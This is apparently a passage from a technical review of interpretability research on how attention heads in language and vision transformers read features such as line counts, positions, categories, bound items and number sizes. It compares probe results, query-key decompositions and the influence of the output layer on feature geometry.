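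Probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model could break lines. The probe had an $R^2$ of 0.74 on Pythia-160m, but the model predicted only 36% of the newlines. The probe reached just 0.49 on Gemma-3-4B, yet the Gemma-3 models predicted between 64% and 75%. Model size was also a poor guide. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted 20%, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this difference to the training data.

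They reproduced the curve but not the mechanism. They didn't test for boundary heads, and because every line had the same width limit, they couldn't tell from their data whether a head matches counts to different widths.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku also represents the rows and columns of large tables on rippled curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how far such results extend by examining table positions, bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, and the magnitude of numbers (in powers of ten) in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

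They also gave every attention head a "twist" score, which compares the distances between a quantity's average vectors before and after the head's query matrix acts on them. A score of 0 means the matrix preserves the pattern of distances, and higher scores mean it distorts the pattern.

| Quantity | Best probe score on new data | Directions needed for 90% of the variance | Highest twist in the Gemma models | Highest twist in Qwen3-4B |
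|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Numeric magnitude | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the single direction for bracket depth mostly separates "outside any bracket" from "inside one", since depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Bracket depth therefore only appears to be the cleanest one-dimensional case. The probe was also right at least 99% of the time on its training data, which suggests that it had largely memorised particular bracket tokens. Table columns are a better example. A probe identified the column at least 98% of the time, and one direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers.

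Indentation in Qwen3-4B comes closest to Haiku's character count. The heads with high twist scores kept the indentation levels in order along their main direction, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For numeric magnitude, Qwen's high-twist heads did not keep the values in order, with correlations of at most 0.23. No model had an orderly curve for magnitude.

Boundary heads work by aligning queries with keys, but Bassi and Tomar measured only the queries. Their scores therefore don't show whether Gemma, which scored low, or Qwen, which scored high, has such heads. A head that rotated a whole curve without distorting it, for example, would preserve every distance and get a twist score of zero. The order measure has a similar limitation, since values on a full circle are not in order along any one direction.

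Their intervention can't settle the question either, because they measured only its effect on the probes. Replacing a token's coordinates in the three main directions with those of a token with another value greatly reduced probe accuracy, while doing the same in random directions usually made almost no difference. Whether the models' own predictions depend on the three main directions remains open.

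### Comparing the sizes of numbers

Number size is easy to find in language models, but there is little evidence that attention scores depend on the shape of its representation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B with an $R^2$ above 0.998 on artificial sentences, but only 0.51 on text from scientific papers. The paper suggests that the next attention layer could learn to read this information, but it does not show that attention heads do so.

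Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a logarithmic arrangement of magnitudes in layers where the models showed little sign of using it. In all 16 of the later layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the distances between the vectors for numbers, durations and lengths followed the differences between their logarithms, so that 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. Yet both models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater. In early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, pushing the vectors along the direction for magnitude affected number comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing them along random directions, compared with only 1.2 times where the pattern was strongest. Cacioli suggests that the pattern comes from training data, in which small numbers are much more common than large ones.

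*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) shows how Qwen2.5-7B can compare two numbers without a query-key score that depends on either. The task was to name the larger of two two-digit numbers. The average vectors for the numbers lay on a curve, but editing the vectors along a single direction was enough to change the answer. One head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies the first number's size to the second number's position. It writes the copy along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that holds the second number's size.

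The residual stream at the second number then represents both sizes in one plane, and a straight line in that plane separates the cases where the first is larger from those where the second is. Neurons in the next two MLP layers make the comparison, and twelve neurons account for most of it. Some respond only to particular ranges of numbers, and later ones combine these responses into a general answer. The head's attention scores play no part in the comparison, so, at least for this task, they don't explain why the model would arrange numbers on a curve or a line.

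Haiku's final line-break decision has a similar form. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the predicted next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. When the two are added, a plane separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this plane predicted newlines with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So within one task, Haiku uses a strongly curved count where a head has to match values at an offset, and much straighter ones where it only has to determine which value is larger. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the smaller range of values at the last step could also explain the difference.

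When a model only has to rank values, straight lines can be explained without query-key scores. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, showing them only comparisons between neighbours. The models also learned to compare distant items, and their item vectors fell roughly into order along a line. Singh's proof assumes that the model ranks items by a fixed weighted sum of their vectors' coordinates and that training penalises long vectors. Any part of a vector that doesn't affect the sum then adds length without improving the answer, so the best solution has no such part and the vectors lie on a line. The proof doesn't describe how the vectors change during training, and in the experiments the line became less distinct when training continued.

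## How are categories, bindings and word identities arranged for attention?

Positions and counts have an order, but many other features, such as the categories "fruit", "vehicle" and "country", don't. In principle, a head can look up such items from random codes, but the strong form of the functional-use explanation predicts that even these features lie along lines or circles if heads use them.

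### Heads that select a category

When Llama-70B reads a list of objects and then a request to find the fruit, a small group of heads attends from the last token of the prompt to the fruit. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) called them filter heads in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, after the programming operation that keeps only the items meeting a condition.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the query holds the condition by saving queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserting them into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. Replacing one head's query was often not enough to change the answer, because other heads compensated, so the researchers used a trained selection procedure to pick out 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. When they replaced all 79 queries, the model ranked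 the fruit first among the listed items in 86% of trials.

The saved queries also worked on lists in other formats and languages. The same heads could select people by profession (84%), landmarks by country (58%) and people by nationality (50%), but they almost never found a rhyming word (4%). When Sharma and colleagues let these heads attend only to the marker that opens the text, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%.

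The keys hold the properties of the items. After inserting the fruit query, Sharma and colleagues swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The model then selected the unrelated item in 78% of trials.

When the query is fixed, the attention score is a weighted sum of the attended token's coordinates, so a filter head acts as a linear probe whose weights come from the prompt. Sharma and colleagues used one such head to sort 238 objects into 16 classes without training a probe. They assigned each object to the class whose query gave the highest score, which works only if the categories are linearly decodable.

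The requirement on shape is weaker. For a head to rank every fruit above every other item, a plane must separate the fruits' keys from the rest. Categories can meet this requirement if each has its own perpendicular direction, if they sit at the corners of a cube, or if they are spread around a circle. A circle would be a poor choice for many categories because neighbouring categories would get similar scores. With 13 evenly spaced categories and a score of 1 for the right one, each of its two neighbours would score 0.89.

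Another result fits separate directions better than a circle. Sharma and colleagues added the queries for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, and the model selected an item from either category in 65% of trials. Because scores are linear in the query, adding two queries adds their scores. If the categories have perpendicular directions, fruits and vehicles each score 1 and everything else scores 0. But suppose five categories lie around a circle, with fruit and vehicle two steps apart. Fruits and vehicles would then each score only 0.19, while the category between them would score 0.62. Adding queries would work on a circle only for neighbouring categories, unless different heads arranged the categories in different orders.

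Models can also select from a list without relying on filter heads. When the question comes before the list, replacing the filter heads' queries has almost no effect on the answer. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model marks each item as a match or not as it reads the list. To test this, they replaced the items' vectors with vectors from runs that asked other questions, so that only one item carried a "match" mark. The model chose that item, even though it was not the answer to either question in the experiment's two main prompts. In this case, the heads at the end need only one yes-or-no feature, so earlier layers could have worked out the match from categories stored in a more complicated form.

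Filter heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which the output-layer theorems don't cover. Liu and Deng (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They passed the directions of many sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models through the next layer's query and key matrices, and the features' participation in attention peaked in the middle of the network.

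### Retrieving a bound item

If a text says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model that can answer "Who loves pie?" must have stored which person goes with which food. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three ways of retrieving the answer:

- In order-based retrieval, the model works out that pie is in the second pair and retrieves the person from the second pair.
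- In word-based retrieval, it looks for the pair that contains the word "pie".
- In pointer-based retrieval, it has already worked out which token holds the answer and uses a pointer to that token.

The pointer is useful because tokens can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain "tea". A head that answers "Who loves tea?" therefore can't find "Tim" by looking for a name marked with "tea".

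To tell the methods apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts. In one example, the original text has Ann loving ale, Joe loving jam, Pete loving pie and Tim loving tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other text, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about her. Just before retrieval starts, they replaced the last token's vector in the original with the one from the other text. Order-based retrieval should then produce "jam", the second food in the original. Word-based retrieval should produce "ale", which the original pairs with Ann, and the pointer should lead to "pie".

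With 20 groups in the text, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, order correctly predicted only about 20% of its answers. Many of its other answers came from groups near the predicted one, so the order signal was still present but imprecise. The word-based and pointer signals each favoured a single group. The pointer mattered more when the answer came first in its group, and the word-based signal mattered more when the answer came last. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

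They then built a formula that adds the three signals and represents order as a bell curve whose width varies along the list. Its predictions for Gemma had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the group given by order scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

If heads matched places in the list with an exact offset score, as in the offset theorem, the score would fall off in the same way around every place. Instead, the signal was sharp at the ends and broad in the middle. This may be partly because the first and last places have neighbours on only one side. The experiment also measured the model's answers, which several heads and layers affect, so it can't show the shape of any one head's keys.

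### Isolating one feature in a head

A head's queries and keys usually carry several features at once. Lee and colleagues, who trained the single head that matched a token among 16, developed a method called contrastive covariance to isolate one feature.

Suppose each token has two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and we want to find the part of the head that matches $z_1$. For each query $q$, choose a key $k^+$ with the same value of $z_1$ as the query, and a key $k^-$ with a different value. Both keys have the same, randomly chosen value of $z_2$. Then average over many examples and subtract:

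$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Each average is a table showing how strongly every query coordinate goes with every key coordinate. The feature $z_2$ contributes equally to both tables and cancels. Write $Q_1$ and $K_1$ for the matrices that carry $z_1$ into the query and the key, and $z_1'$ for the value in the key that doesn't match. If the two features are independent and average zero, what remains is

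$$\Delta C = Q_1\big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top]\big)K_1^\top$$

Singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions called singular vectors, one for queries and one for keys, in order of strength. Lee and colleagues estimated a feature's dimension by counting how many pairs make up 99% of the table's total squared size.

The method worked on their trained head, where they knew the right answer. For a feature made of three independent bits, it found three dimensions. The keys lay at the eight corners of a cube, and queries with the same bits lay at the same corners. It also recovered the round cloud formed by the Gaussian values.

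The method no longer reliably recovered the true dimensions when the two features together needed more dimensions than the head had, as when two six-bit features shared a head of dimension 8. The head still matched the bits accurately, but it compressed the features into overlapping directions (superposition), so that a bit of one interacted with bits of the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible, because some interference does no harm as long as the right token still gets the highest score. A low dimension count in a real head could therefore mean either that the feature is simple or that the head has compressed it into few dimensions.

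### Categories, order and words in Llama

Lee and colleagues applied the method to three filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Each category took one dimension. This might seem to show that each category is a straight-line feature, but it follows partly from the method. They ran the comparison separately for each category, so every prompt used for "fruit" asked for fruit. If the query is about the same in all of them, with average $\bar q$, then

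$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\,(\bar k_{\text{fruit}} - \bar k_{\text{other}})^\top$$

This table has rank 1 regardless of how the individual fruits are arranged. Whether their keys form a ring or a cloud, the method returns only the direction from the average non-fruit key to the average fruit key.

The swaps are stronger evidence that the heads use these directions. In 1,000 new lists, Lee and colleagues took one token from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the five-dimensional category part of their keys. Much of the attention moved to the other token, far more than when they swapped a random five-dimensional part. But some attention stayed on the original token, so the keys must contain other features that affect the score.

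With 13 categories, the keys formed separate clusters, and related categories lay near each other, such as countries near states and cities, and fruit near food. Random codes would not produce this pattern, and a head that had to select fruit but no other food would do better without it. This similarity may come from how words occur together in text, as it does for months in the word-embedding models that Karkada and colleagues studied. The similarity could also help a head that has to include fruit when a prompt asks for food.

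The binding prompts listed nine objects and the labelled boxes that held them, then asked which box held one of the objects. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues moved the same queried object to different places in the list and compared the key of the box in the object's place with the keys of the other boxes. To isolate the word, they compared a box label's key when the text paired the label with the queried object and when it paired the label with a different object.

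| Feature | Dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Each of five noun categories | 1 |
| Place in the list of pairs | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the paired word | Usually 9 or 10 |

The count for order is more informative than the count for categories, because the comparison used queries for all nine places. Nine unrelated codes could have produced up to eight dimensions, so the heads store order in a much more compact form. If this part of the score alone can select a middle place, the keys for the places can't lie on a straight line, because a middle point on a line can never score highest. They could lie on an arc, a parabola or many other curves. Lee and colleagues plotted the places and found that queries and keys for the same place aligned, but did not fit a curve to them. The single-matrix test that follows from the offset theorem could narrow the possibilities.

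Word identity takes more dimensions, but far fewer than one for each word in the vocabulary. The number of dimensions stopped rising once Lee and colleagues had included enough different words, so it doesn't simply reflect how many they used. Ten dimensions are enough for lookup in a list of nine items. With random codes of ten coordinates and scores multiplied by 10, the matching item would get about 97% of the attention on average. A head can therefore use word identity in about ten dimensions without placing the words along any line or circle, though this calculation doesn't show that Llama uses random codes.

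Swapping either the order part or the word part of two boxes' keys moved some attention from the correct box to the other. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. So one head can use both retrieval methods, and their contributions add up in its score. Lee and colleagues also ran category and binding swaps in Qwen3-4B, but they give the dimension counts only for Llama.

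Because the score is linear in the query, they could also divide it into an order part, a word part and a remainder. In their worked example, the word part contributed more than the order part, and the remainder was visible. The order part also gave some score to a wrong box, an error that could be hard to see in the attention weights after softmax. The division isn't unique if the order and word directions overlap, because whichever part they remove first also takes the shared portion.

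For unordered features, the evidence contradicts the strong form of the explanation. Heads use categories and word identities by reading them linearly from a few dimensions, but this doesn't require the values to follow a line or a circle. The arrangements found so far look more like clusters.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The contrastive method requires researchers to choose a feature in advance. A more open-ended approach is to decompose the query-key matrix and treat its singular vectors as candidate features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) explains why this might work.

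Suppose a head should give a high score only when the query token has feature $a$ and the key token has feature $b$. A simple solution is to make the query-key matrix a multiple of $ab^\top$, because the score for tokens $x$ and $y$ is then proportional to $(a^\top x)(b^\top y)$. This matrix has only one pair of singular vectors with a nonzero singular value, and they point along $a$ and $b$. Franco and colleagues prove that training leads to this solution if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. If they aren't, the singular vectors tilt away from $a$ and $b$ to compensate for the overlap between features. In a small model trained with features as uneven as those they estimated in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features was still above 0.75.

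Franco and colleagues also found that adding an attention head to their small model changed how it stored features. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The added head had to attend whenever the attending token contained one particular feature and the attended token contained another. Those two features became perpendicular to all the others, and the head's main singular vectors aligned with the two features.

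When the head had four such pairs to match, the pair that mattered most for attention began to align first. In one run, the singular vector for the most important feature settled around training step 1,500. The one for the next feature settled by about step 4,000, and that feature itself then shifted abruptly.

This is direct evidence that attention can influence how stored features are arranged, though here it gave them separate directions instead of placing them on a common line or circle. Attention wasn't the only influence, since Franco and colleagues attribute the perpendicular arrangement to the penalty for reconstructing features badly. They also defined every feature as a single direction, so the model couldn't have represented one as a curve.

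No one has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with the singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors align with features, and only a few features matter at a time, then a few singular-vector pairs should account for why a head attends more to one token than to the others. They examined heads in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 that help identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. In Pythia, one to four pairs were typically enough after training.

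The important pairs often had some of the smallest singular values, so the result doesn't come only from a few dominant directions in the matrix. It also disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same. This supports alignment but can't show what a singular vector represents. Some singular vectors may point in a direction that most of the model's vectors share, rather than along a particular feature.

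Singular vectors are also poorly suited to finding circles. If a head computes an offset score from values represented on a circle, the query-key matrix acts on the circle's plane as a scaled rotation. The two singular values are then equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are equally valid singular vectors. The decomposition can therefore identify the plane but not how the represented values are arranged within it.

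### How much of a score do sparse features explain?

Sparse autoencoders provide candidate features without anyone specifying them in advance. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that included the banana example, Kamath and colleagues computed a sum over pairs of these features. The sum equals the true attention score only because it also includes terms for constant biases and the autoencoder's errors. It explains attention only to the extent that recognisable feature pairs account for most of the total, and they give no overall figure for this share.

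In these examples, several feature pairs contribute to attention scores at once. After a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model reads "Aunt Mary" again and predicts "Sue". Some heads' scores rise when a "Mary" feature in the query meets a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and also when both tokens have a feature for names of aunts or uncles. There was little interaction between "Mary" and the aunt-or-uncle feature, so the heads were making at least two separate comparisons. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of a chosen set of heads made the model predict generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

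Other cases remain partly unexplained. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not fully trace how the model computed that feature because of reconstruction errors. They also had to search by hand for features that lowered the scores of competing tokens. These features affect the attention weights as much as features that raise the chosen token's score.

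An earlier dictionary method, which Lee and colleagues list among related work, learns separate features for queries and keys, then a mask that removes the feature pairs attention doesn't need. In three layers of GPT-2 small, the mask could remove more than 99.9% of the pairs while the method still reproduced the attention patterns closely. That figure makes the result look simpler than it is, because most of the learned features never became active. Among features that did, the mask removed between 80% and 90% of the pairs, leaving tens of thousands, many of them hard to interpret.

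In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such pairs can predict a head's output. They turned pairs into rules for GPT-2 small, such as predicting a certain output feature when "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules described most output features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers. Some failures came from competition between tokens. One feature usually responded to the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text drew attention away and suppressed it. Other features depended on how often a word had appeared, which a rule about a single pair of tokens can't express.

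Looking at one head at a time can also miss part of a feature. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacement features for an attention layer of an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that models spread features across heads. The Llama result is consistent with this, since changing the model's category selection reliably required replacing queries in 79 heads.

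A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, so it represents a curve as several features that respond to neighbouring stretches of it, as with Haiku's character counts. Fully explaining a head's scores with such features would establish which directions the head reads, but not whether the underlying values form clusters, a circle or an irregular curve.

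## Is attention's demand separate from the output layer's?

Even when attention reads a feature, the feature may be linear because of the output layer. If the unembedding needs the feature in the same form as the heads do, the log-odds argument already explains why it is linear, and attention adds nothing to the explanation. To attribute the linearity to attention, we need to know how far attention's demand can be separated from the output layer's.

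### Reading a feature and training it

Independence from the output layer can mean that the unembedding doesn't use the directions that carry a feature, so moving a vector along them has no direct effect on the log-odds. It can also mean that the prediction loss played no part in shaping the feature.

The second kind of independence is impossible in a model trained only on next-token prediction, apart from any penalty on large weights. If $y^*$ is the correct next token and the loss is $L = -\log P(y^*)$, its gradient at the final vector $h$ is

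$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_y P(y)\,u_y - u_{y^*}$$

The output layer's error signal is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's vector. Training sends this signal back through every earlier layer, so the output layer influences everything the model learns.

But the signal changes direction on the way. Suppose token $i$ attends to token $j$. Let $v_j$ be what the head would copy from $j$ alone, $o_i$ the weighted average that it actually copies, and $g$ the gradient at the head's output. Leaving out normalisation, the part of the gradient that reaches $x_j$ through its key is

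$$\alpha_{ij}\; g^\top (v_j - o_i)\; W_{QK}^\top x_i$$

Everything before $W_{QK}^\top x_i$ is a single number, which depends on the output layer through $g$ and determines whether the score should rise or fall and by how much. $x_j$ moves along $W_{QK}^\top x_i$, which depends only on the query-key matrix and the attending token. Training can therefore rearrange a feature along directions that a head reads and the unembedding doesn't.

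The functional-use explanation can hardly require attention's demand to be independent of the loss, because a head's use of a feature affects training only if it improves predictions. The clearest test cases are features that the unembedding doesn't read, since the log-odds argument can't explain their shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a likely example, because the output layer has to predict whether the next token is a newline but never has to output the count. Even for these features, attention isn't the only possible explanation, since MLP layers, value matrices and penalties on large weights also influence the vectors.

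### Position vectors and GPT-2's shared matrix

This kind of independence is easy to check in GPT-2 because each token's embedding is also its unembedding vector. Comparing position vectors with token vectors therefore shows how much position information the output layer can read.

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors and 50,257 token vectors, each with 768 coordinates. Singular value decomposition shows that about 30 directions capture the position vectors very well, while the token vectors spread over many more. The position directions mostly coincide with the directions in which the token vectors are weakest.

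This result is based on the squared length of each token direction's projection onto the 30-dimensional position subspace. This score ranges from 0 to 1, and its average over all 768 token directions must be 30/768, or about 0.04. If the position subspace were random, every token direction would score close to 0.04. Instead, the high scores cluster among the weakest token directions. This pattern is much better evidence than small cosine similarities between individual vectors would be, because two random 768-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude.

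The separation is only approximate, and the position subspace also overlaps slightly with some of the strongest token directions. This overlap may matter less than it seems because the strongest token direction is almost exactly the average of all the token vectors. Log-odds depend on differences between token vectors, so whatever all tokens share cancels out. The individual coordinates suggest the same explanation, since position is concentrated in a few dozen of them, where the token vectors tend to have large averages but vary less than elsewhere.

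The query and key matrices in the first layer respond strongly to the top few position directions. The input weights of the first MLP layer respond strongly to the main token directions but hardly at all to the main position directions. So the early attention heads can use the helix that GPT-2's position vectors form, while the first MLP layer and the unembedding respond very little to it.

This is the best evidence that attention's demand can be separate from the output layer's. The output layer may still help determine which subspace the helix lies in. A position vector that overlapped with the token vectors would make some words more likely at that position in every text, and training would discourage this. But many shapes would fit in the same subspace, so avoiding the token vectors doesn't explain why the position vectors form a helix.

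### Normalisation and later layers

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the residual stream, which rescales the vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains can undo orthogonality. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate of one gives a dot product of 1. Position has some protection because it uses mostly separate coordinates, and a gain can't create overlap between vectors that share no coordinates. A large gain on the position coordinates would still magnify the small overlap that exists.

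Rescaling also gives position an indirect effect. If the rest of the final vector has length 10 and position adds a perpendicular component of length 5, the total length is 11.2, and rescaling shrinks the log-odds by about 11%. Position would then make the predictions less confident without favouring any particular word.

These orthogonality measurements apply to the vectors before the first layer. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) notes that earlier analyses of position vectors generally looked only at this stage. In GPT-2 small, the helix that the early layers rebuild lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original, so the separation probably lasts at least until the third layer. Later layers can convert position into preferences for particular words, such as those that often begin a text, and write these preferences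 along unembedding directions. The output layer would then read the result of a computation on position, so it would not require the helix to have any particular shape.

A direct test would be to remove the position subspace from the final vector while keeping the normalisation factor fixed. If the loss hardly changed, the output layer would be making little direct use of any position information left in that vector.

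### A head that reads the model's prediction

For other features, the two demands coincide. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

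The head can find the earlier "love" only if its query carries the information that the model is about to predict "love". By the log-odds argument, a prediction has to appear along the word's unembedding direction by the end of the network, so it may already be there one layer earlier.

McDougall and colleagues tested this using only the model's weights. They computed the query-key score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, using one token's unembedding vector as the query input and the first MLP layer's output for the other as the key input. For 95.72% of tokens, the query scored highest with the same token's key.

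Because the shared matrix makes a token's unembedding vector its starting vector too, the head might instead be matching identical words, whether or not the model is predicting them. So the researchers repeated the calculation with the first MLP layer's output on both sides, and same-token pairs stood out much less. Another head, known to attend to earlier copies of the current word, showed the opposite pattern. Copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

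The researchers then measured how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this mechanism explains. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly and, within that output, only the part that lowered each token's own score. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's probabilities.

That experiment didn't restrict what the query could read. Computing each token's attention score using only its own unembedding direction in the query recovered just 25% of the effect. Adding the directions of closely related words, such as plurals, and fitting a scale and a constant for every token raised this to 61%. In sentences about two people, the part of the query input perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector mattered slightly more than the part along it.

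A vector perpendicular to one word's unembedding vector can still overlap with those of thousands of other words, as the improvement from adding related words suggests. So it does not follow that the rest of the query carries a code that only attention uses. What this perpendicular part represents is unknown.

For at least part of the query, then, the output-layer argument already gives a reason for the linear direction that the head uses. That argument may not cover the keys, which depend on the first MLP layer's rewritten version of each word. When McDougall and colleagues removed the original token vectors from the residual stream just after this layer, GPT-2's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers hardly need the vectors that the embedding shares with the unembedding. A single attention score can combine a query feature that the output layer reads with a key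 feature that it may not.

### Query-key structure in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most are trained without next-token prediction. Some learn to classify images, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. The DINO models are trained to give consistent outputs for different views of an image, while MAE and SimMIM reconstruct hidden patches. If attention's requirements did not depend on the output task, query-key structure should look similar in all these models.

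*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip et al., 2024) examined 16 models from six families by splitting each head's query-key matrix into pairs of singular vectors. Patches attend to similar patches when the two vectors in a pair point the same way, and to dissimilar ones when the vectors point in different directions, as when an animal's face attends to its eyes and nose. In most models, patches attended more to similar patches in early layers and more to dissimilar ones in later layers. Singular vectors in early layers usually represented colour or texture and sometimes position, while those in later layers represented parts and whole objects.

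Attention in the late layers depended on the training task. SimMIM attended more to similar patches in its last few layers, but a version fine-tuned for classification attended less to them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the task influences the last layers more because they are closer to the output. I-JEPA doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it predicts internal representations of hidden regions, yet its main network behaved like a classifier. SimMIM is still a useful case because its output task and query-key structure both changed while its architecture stayed the same.

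*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares position and content in DINOv2 and in a classifier of similar design. It defines a patch's position vector as the average vector at that place in the grid over 5,000 images, minus the overall average, and content as whatever remains. Interactions that involve content made up most of the query-key scores in both models. A linear probe found no position information in the content part, but removing each position's average guarantees this result. The average content vector is then zero at every position, so a linear classifier can't detect position even if the spread of the vectors still depends on it.

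Some pairs of singular vectors responded almost entirely to position. In DINOv2, these included left-to-right and top-to-bottom gradients and wave-like patterns. DINOv2's position vectors, plotted along their three main directions, formed a nearly flat sheet in every layer, preserving the layout of the grid. The classifier's position vectors collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer.

A flat sheet encodes position along a straight line in each of two directions, so a head can use it to rank patches but not to pick out one in the middle. A flat sheet also could not produce the wave-like patterns, so DINOv2's position vectors probably also have smaller, curved components that the plots don't show.

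DINOv2 also had stronger interactions between content and position than the classifier did, as we would expect if attention preserved the sheet by using it. But the two models had different training tasks and data, so the comparison can't separate attention's influence from the output layer's.

We can't infer the shape of position vectors from their importance either. *Geometry without Position?* (Shi, Birsak and colleagues, 2026) matched patches between two views of a scene using 14 models. Removing DINOv2's position vectors raised the matching error from 12.6 to 38.1, and shuffling them raised it to 65.3. But the error was only 9.9 when both views had the same shuffled order. CLIP gave a similar result. Matching patches across views evidently requires consistent labels for places, but the labels don't have to follow the layout of the grid. The test compares the models' output vectors rather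 than their attention scores, so individual heads may still need the original order.

### Patches of the same object

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether patch vectors show which patches belong to the same object. The best probe multiplied two patch vectors through a low-rank matrix, as a query-key score does.

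| Model | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent outputs for different views | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Image classification | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | None | 72.6% |

A linear probe did much worse, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the model represents sameness quadratically. But their linear probe scored each patch separately and added the two scores. For objects A and B, the scores for the pairs AA and BB add up to twice the score for AB, so the probe can't rank both matching pairs above the mixed one. It would fail even if every patch carried a perfectly linear label for its object. The result shows that the comparison needs a product, which attention provides, but it doesn't show how the object labels are arranged.

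In an image with four identical cars, the differences between matching patches on different cars formed separate clusters, much like the noun categories in Llama. The signal may also depend partly on the distance between patches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that probes recognised two patches as part of the same object less often the further apart they were, and suggested that the signal reflects local coherence in the image.

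The evidence that attention uses the signal is weak. In the middle layers of DINOv2, attention weights correlated with the probe's scores at 0.16 and 0.20, or about 3% and 4% of the variance. Shuffling the part of the vectors that the probe reads raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, so the output task benefits from the information. But the shuffle affected every later computation as well as the query-key scores.

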